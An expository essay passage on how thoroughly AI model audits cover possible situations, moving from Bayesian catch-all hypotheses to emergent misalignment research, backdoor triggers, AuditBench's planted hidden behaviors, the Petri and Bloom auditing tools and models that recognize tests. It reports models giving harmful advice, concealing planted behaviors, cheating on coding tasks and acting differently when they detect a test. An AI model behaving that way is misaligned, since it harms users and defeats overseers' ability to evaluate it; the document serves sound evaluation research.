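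Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept this objection. They define the catch-all as the set of all probability distributions over the evidence that no current hypothesis covers. Following an earlier suggestion by Shimony, they don't give it a definite weight, and they leave its predictions undefined too. People can still compare the listed hypotheses, but they can't calculate how probable any of them is overall. Maze testers therefore can't calculate the information gain from testing the catch-all either.

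A new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella, expecting infection in 1% of dishes from a careful kitchen and 20% from a careless one. All five tests are positive. If the two kinds of kitchen were equally likely beforehand, a careless one is now over three million times as likely as a careful one, but even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about three times in 10,000. The inspector then considers a third explanation, that the test strips are contaminated and every test comes out positive. If this explanation starts with the same probability as the others, it ends up 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

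The inspector thought of the strips because the results were surprising under both hypotheses. But the maze testers' results don't seem to need another explanation, because if the agent's goal is the corner, it has an 86% probability of running there in all of the first three mazes.

Reusing old results to support a new hypothesis is also risky. Bayesian updating normally guarantees that predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because people can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit the past data perfectly. The paper offers a version that restores a form of the guarantee by not letting new hypotheses gain an advantage from old evidence. If a goal was invented to explain a strange run, this is another reason to check it on new runs.

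### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good alternatives to their theories. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to modern ones. At each stage, he argues, the available evidence also supported the later theories, but nobody had thought of them yet. He concludes that today's fundamental theories probably also have well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of.

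*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* works out what this would mean for the catch-all. If there is probably an unknown theory at least as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all should have at least about the same weight as the best theory. Eliminating the other known theories can then raise the best one to

P(best) / [P(best) + P(catch-all)],

which is at most about one half. Finding one of the missing theories doesn't remove the problem, since there may be more.

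Many philosophers are unwilling to give up a theory because of a rival that nobody has described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Philip Kitcher's demand to "give us a rival explanation" first. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues more specifically that the historical record shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that one exists in any particular case. A long and vigorous search that finds no plausible rival could also become evidence that there is none.

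The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an unlisted goal if there was one. Suppose the testers think there is a 50% chance that the agent has an unlisted goal, and that their search would find such a goal 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the agent has one falls to 17%. If the search would succeed only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44%. Stanford's examples give reason to doubt high estimates of this success rate, especially when the testers all have the same training.

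But maze testers have an advantage over scientists who can only compare theories, because they can run the agent in the mazes where every candidate goal predicts the same behavior. They will see it go to a door even if no one had thought of doors. Stanford's argument is therefore a serious objection to relying only on a longer list of candidates, but it has less force against testers who also run the agent in randomly chosen mazes.

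## Coverage in tests of language models

The maze testers could draw at random from 1,000 numbered mazes. Testers of a language model have no such collection, because a situation is any prompt a user might write or any task someone might give the model as an agent. Records of real use are the closest substitute, but they come from older models and leave out uses nobody has tried yet.

Prompts also have no natural list of features. Each has a topic, a language, a length, a tone and a format, and testers could divide any of these in many ways. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. Adding "in the maritime industry" to the question "How do I make a quick buck?" changes little by most measures, yet one model described below gave harmful answers only to the longer version.

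Candidate goals are also harder to define precisely. "Be a helpful, honest assistant" does not give the probability of any particular answer. Testers can get a usable prediction by running an earlier version of the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give a model the same prompts before and after extra training and compare how often each kind of bad answer appears. If the earlier version gives almost no harmful advice, and every candidate goal implies that the training changed nothing outside the subject it covered, then every candidate goal predicts a rate close to zero on other subjects, which testers can check.

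### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their study in January 2026.

Researchers *fine-tuned* several finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them further on a small dataset. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the dataset had 6,000 examples, each a request for code followed by code with a security flaw. None of the examples labeled the code as insecure. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AIs should rule the world, and when a user complained about a husband, it suggested poisoning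 him.

Before seeing those answers, a tester might have listed two candidate goals: "write insecure code but otherwise act as before" and "go along with any harmful request". The second describes a *jailbroken* model. The candidates predict different behavior when a user asks for something dangerous, but both predict an ordinary answer to a user who is bored or unhappy.

The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers had picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

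If 6% of answers are misaligned, testers need only 49 answers to randomly drawn questions like these for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. But the 48 questions are not a sample of real use. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reuses 44 of the team's prompts and describes them as prompts that might elicit misaligned behavior. In its breakdown, ten concern health, seven ask for unethical advice and only two are open-ended remarks such as "hey I feel bored".

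Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, describes in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the controls for an experiment in which a model became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The misalignment disappeared when the team replaced the insecure code with secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The team also found almost no misalignment when the users in the training data asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The model trained on insecure code also behaved differently from a jailbroken model, in that it still refused most harmful requests.

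The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger could have asked all 48 questions many times and found nothing wrong.

### An accidental discovery

Betley told Quanta Magazine that the result was "like a totally accidental finding". The team had been studying whether models can describe their own behavior. They asked the model trained on insecure code to rate the security of its code, and it answered 15 out of 100. They looked further after they asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human values, and it gave a low score of 40.

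They next asked the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The two obvious candidates, "go along with any harmful request" and "write insecure code but otherwise act as before", predict different responses to this request, and the refusal counted against the first. A tester who asked only questions on which the candidates disagreed could have settled on the second and stopped. The team went on to ask harmless questions, for which both candidates predicted ordinary answers, and the model's answers revealed its misalignment.

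In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. The people the team asked to predict it in a small survey did not expect it either. A longer list of candidates would therefore probably have left this one out too.

The same group later found by accident that some models they had trained to use 19th-century names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were still the 19th century. Evans also describes an unplanned case at the AI company Anthropic, which had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure their capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies.

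Emergent misalignment doesn't happen in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each, only two showed it both times. They also found that it appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. Evans had reported that the models trained on secure and insecure code differed very early in training. Whichever pattern is more common, testers can't assume that a version of a model that shows no misalignment will still show none after more training.

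### Cues that resemble the training data

Developers can try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing good training examples with the bad ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this can hide the problem instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip.

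Fish played the same role here as doors in the maze example. If the candidate goals for this model are "give good recipes" and "put poison in fish recipes", they predict different behavior only when someone asks for a fish recipe. A tester who only tests situations where the predictions differ would have no reason to mention a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This time the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

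| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Standard questions | Same questions, answered as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even these averages hide differences between questions. On some, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share increased, so a tester who used only a few questions could misjudge which model was more misaligned.

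Cues also explain an apparent conflict between two findings on repairing these models. Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples and still found misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. The two teams tested different situations, so both results can be right.

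One of the original controls, a model trained on data in which the requests for insecure code stated a reason, had seemed harmless. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that data, it gave misaligned answers to questions that mentioned an educational purpose.

These results suggest that testers can draw their list of features from the training data. For each kind of material in it, they can write ordinary questions that share its topic or format. If 1% of real questions concern the sea and a model gives misaligned answers to 5% of those, testing sea questions as a separate group cuts the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one from about 6,000 to 59.

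The list of situations to test has to include format as well as topic. In another experiment that Evans describes, 3% of the training data consisted of harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, written in a slightly different format from the rest. The model answered as Hitler only when a question used the format of those facts.

### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Researchers also plant behaviors in models to see whether auditors can find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to admit to these behaviors. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a cue. For example, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

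In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) measured how often the behaviors appeared in answers to ordinary chat prompts. The rates ranged from over 80% for flattery to about 0.01% for contextual optimism. At these rates, a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once would take two random answers for flattery and about 30,000 for contextual optimism.

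The auditor in AuditBench was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote its own messages to the model under test and, after a fixed amount of work, made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The table shows the success rate for different ways of choosing prompts.

| How the auditor got its prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| It wrote its own | 35.5% |
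| It wrote its own and could also read conversations generated by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| It wrote its own and could also have a second model write a varied batch of prompts | 51.6–58.0%, depending on the type of prompt |

Petri's conversations came from a standard set of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. They helped the auditor identify some behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong, which it identified in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without Petri. But when models withheld information to protect animals, the auditor identified the behavior in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 without Petri. Auditors that read Petri's summaries sent about a third as many test prompts of their own, and in half of those audits they used the prompts to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As with disagreement-driven selection,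 a short list of hypotheses had narrowed the tests.

The success of the varied batches supports broader testing, but it does not show how much variety itself helped, because the batches also supplied more prompts and did not depend on the auditor using the tool well. In two-thirds of the audits where the auditor had to write its own prompts for one of these tools, it never used the tool.

A batch can reveal a feature that nobody had listed, as happened with contextual optimism. One tool had the model under test write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then checked how the model treated people from different companies. The auditor identified the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. But for the most difficult group of models in AuditBench, no tool improved the success rate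 by more than 2.1 percentage points.

An auditor may also miss a planted behavior because the model rarely shows it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models, using preregistered criteria. On prompts meant to trigger the behavior, a model had to show it in more than half of its answers. The confidence interval for the increase over the original model's rate also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

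Seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included the one with planted flattery and the one with a planted secret loyalty to Russia's interests. A model could have the behavior and still fail, for instance because it showed the behavior in only 40% of its answers, or because the original model flattered users almost as much. Researchers who use planted behaviors to measure coverage should run such a check first. Otherwise they can't tell whether an auditor who saw nothing chose the wrong prompts or the right ones.

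### How Petri and Bloom choose scenarios

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an audit starts from a *seed*, a short description of a scenario. An auditor model invents a user and a setting from the seed and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattering the user unprompted or doing something dangerous.

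Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 new scenarios, bringing the library to more than 170 seeds. AuditBench's weak result came from the first version and 106 seeds, so it may understate what the current library can find. But testers choose seeds by tag or write their own, and the library reflects what its writers worried about. If a model behaved well in 170 real conversations drawn at random, the rule of three would put its rate of bad behavior below about 1.8%, but good behavior on 170 seeds doesn't support that limit because the seeds aren't a random sample of real use.

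Bloom, which Anthropic has built into the new version of Petri, examines one behavior in depth. The user describes the behavior, and the program analyzes it, generates scenarios, runs them and judges the results. Anthropic lists diversity both as a setting for generating the scenarios and as a measure that Bloom reports for the whole set.

Measuring diversity can expose a set of scenarios that are nearly all alike, but it doesn't measure how well the scenarios represent real use. A hundred very different scenarios about flattery might include none in which the user mentions an employer. Bloom also needs a description of the behavior to look for, so it can test a listed behavior in new situations but cannot by itself search for an unlisted one.

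Testers could still use both tools to meet a coverage requirement. They would have to state which uses the audit should represent, divide those uses into groups and fix the number of scenarios for each group before seeing any results. Within each group, they would draw real requests at random and turn them into seeds. They would also report which groups were not tested. Evans told 80,000 Hours that if misalignment arises by accident, very varied testing might at least turn up slightly worse behavior somewhere, which testers could then investigate.

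### A coverage requirement for one audit

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a chat model on six datasets, including its own code, and plans to offer it as a general assistant and a coding agent. The candidate goals all predict that the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning, except perhaps when it writes code. The table sketches a requirement for this invented audit. The last column shows what the testers could conclude if they confirmed no deviations, with 95% confidence for each limit.

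| What the testers run | Number of tests | Limit on the share of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Requests drawn at random from real use | 300 | 1% of real use |
| 60 requests on each of 15 subjects | 900 | 5% of requests on any one subject |
| 60 ordinary questions with the topic of each training dataset, and 60 with its format | 720 | 5% of questions with any one topic or format |
| 10 requests for each of 12 combinations of ten yes/no features | 120 | 26% of requests with any one setting of three features |
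| Coding tasks drawn at random from real projects | 60 | 5% of such tasks |

The whole audit takes 2,100 tests. That is practical for chat models, since Domingues and colleagues use 3,202 test items for each model. The coding tasks would take up a disproportionate share of the budget, because an agent may work on one for hours.

The 15 subjects follow the example of Domingues and colleagues, who sort their items into 15 subject areas and eight kinds of misbehavior. They leave out items from the subject a model was fine-tuned on, to measure how far misalignment spreads beyond it. An auditor should keep those items, since Dubiński and colleagues found the most misalignment in prompts that resembled the training data. The questions about the six datasets' topics and formats are included for this reason.

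The 12 combinations form a covering array, so every combination of settings for any three features occurs at least once. The features might include whether the user names an employer, whether the conversation is long, whether the model has access to tools and whether the prompt mentions that someone will review the answer. The details still have to vary between requests, because if every user who named an employer worked at the same bank, the tests would miss contextual optimism toward Anthropic's researchers.

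Each limit in the table holds on its own. To be 95% sure that the limits for all 15 subjects hold at once, the testers need 112 requests per subject instead of 60. They can send fewer requests by doing this only for the subjects where harmful answers would matter most.

Before starting, the testers also decide what counts as a deviation. A judge model can read all the answers first, but people should check the ones it flags. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two judge models score the same 100 answers, the models agreed only moderately. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of normal answers, people have about 21 extra answers to read. Missing harmful answers is more serious, because if the judge catches only 80% of them, the limit from the 300 random requests rises from 1% to about 1.2%. When people confirm that an answer is harmful, the testers repeat the prompt, say 20 times, with both the new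 model and the version before fine-tuning.

Testers should record the kind of deviation as well as the number. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment, so a single overall score could have made it look safe.

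### When a model recognizes a test

All these limits depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says a key problem for evaluations is that models may recognize a test and behave differently as a result.

Suppose a model deviates in 5% of real use but never in a conversation that it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, only one test in ten can reveal anything. It then deviates in 0.5% of the tests, and the testers need 598 of them, not 59, for a 95% chance of seeing a deviation. In general, if the model recognizes a share *r* of the tests, *n* clean results limit the deviations in real use to about

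3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)].

As *r* approaches 1, the limit becomes useless, and if the model recognizes every test, no number of tests will help.

The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognize every kind of test. This is doubtful because scenarios in which the model could do great damage often look contrived. A model might recognize nearly all of these tests but few of the everyday ones. The testers would then have a sound limit for ordinary requests and almost no evidence about dangerous situations.

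Testers can only estimate *r*. Petri's judge scores each transcript for signs that the model recognized the test, but a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic considers the number of remarks about being tested less reliable than a measure it calls the realism win rate. In scenarios that tempt a coding agent to cheat for a better score, giving Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code raised that rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Realistic surroundings were not enough to make a scenario seem real when the task itself was implausible or the stakes were very high.

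UK AISI built a tool on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Dish, Anthropic's add-on for Petri, runs tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use. Petri can also filter out unrealistic messages from its auditor, but Meridian Labs leaves this filter off by default.

In the invented audit, the 300 requests from real use are probably the hardest to recognize as tests, because real users wrote them. The prompts built from combinations of features are more likely to look artificial. Testers could rerun some of the real requests with one feature changed, which would keep most of the original wording. Agent tasks are harder to make realistic, since testers have to imitate the files, tools and people that the agent would deal with.

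Kane and colleagues tried to get models to reveal hidden misbehavior through prompting, which does not require finding the situation that triggers it. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One model stopped warning users about obvious dangers under those instructions. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal this behavior, but none distinguished them from control models that always behaved well.

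The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on open examples of the bad behavior, but let the training change only a small part of each model's parameters. At 5%, the models that already had the hidden behavior learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls. The training examples never mentioned whether anyone would review the answers.

This approach reduces the need to cover situations, but testers must supply examples of each behavior they want to check. The examples may not need to match the behavior exactly. Using examples that were only related to the planted behaviors, the method also distinguished the original model from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the earlier check. Kane and colleagues have not yet established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behavior.
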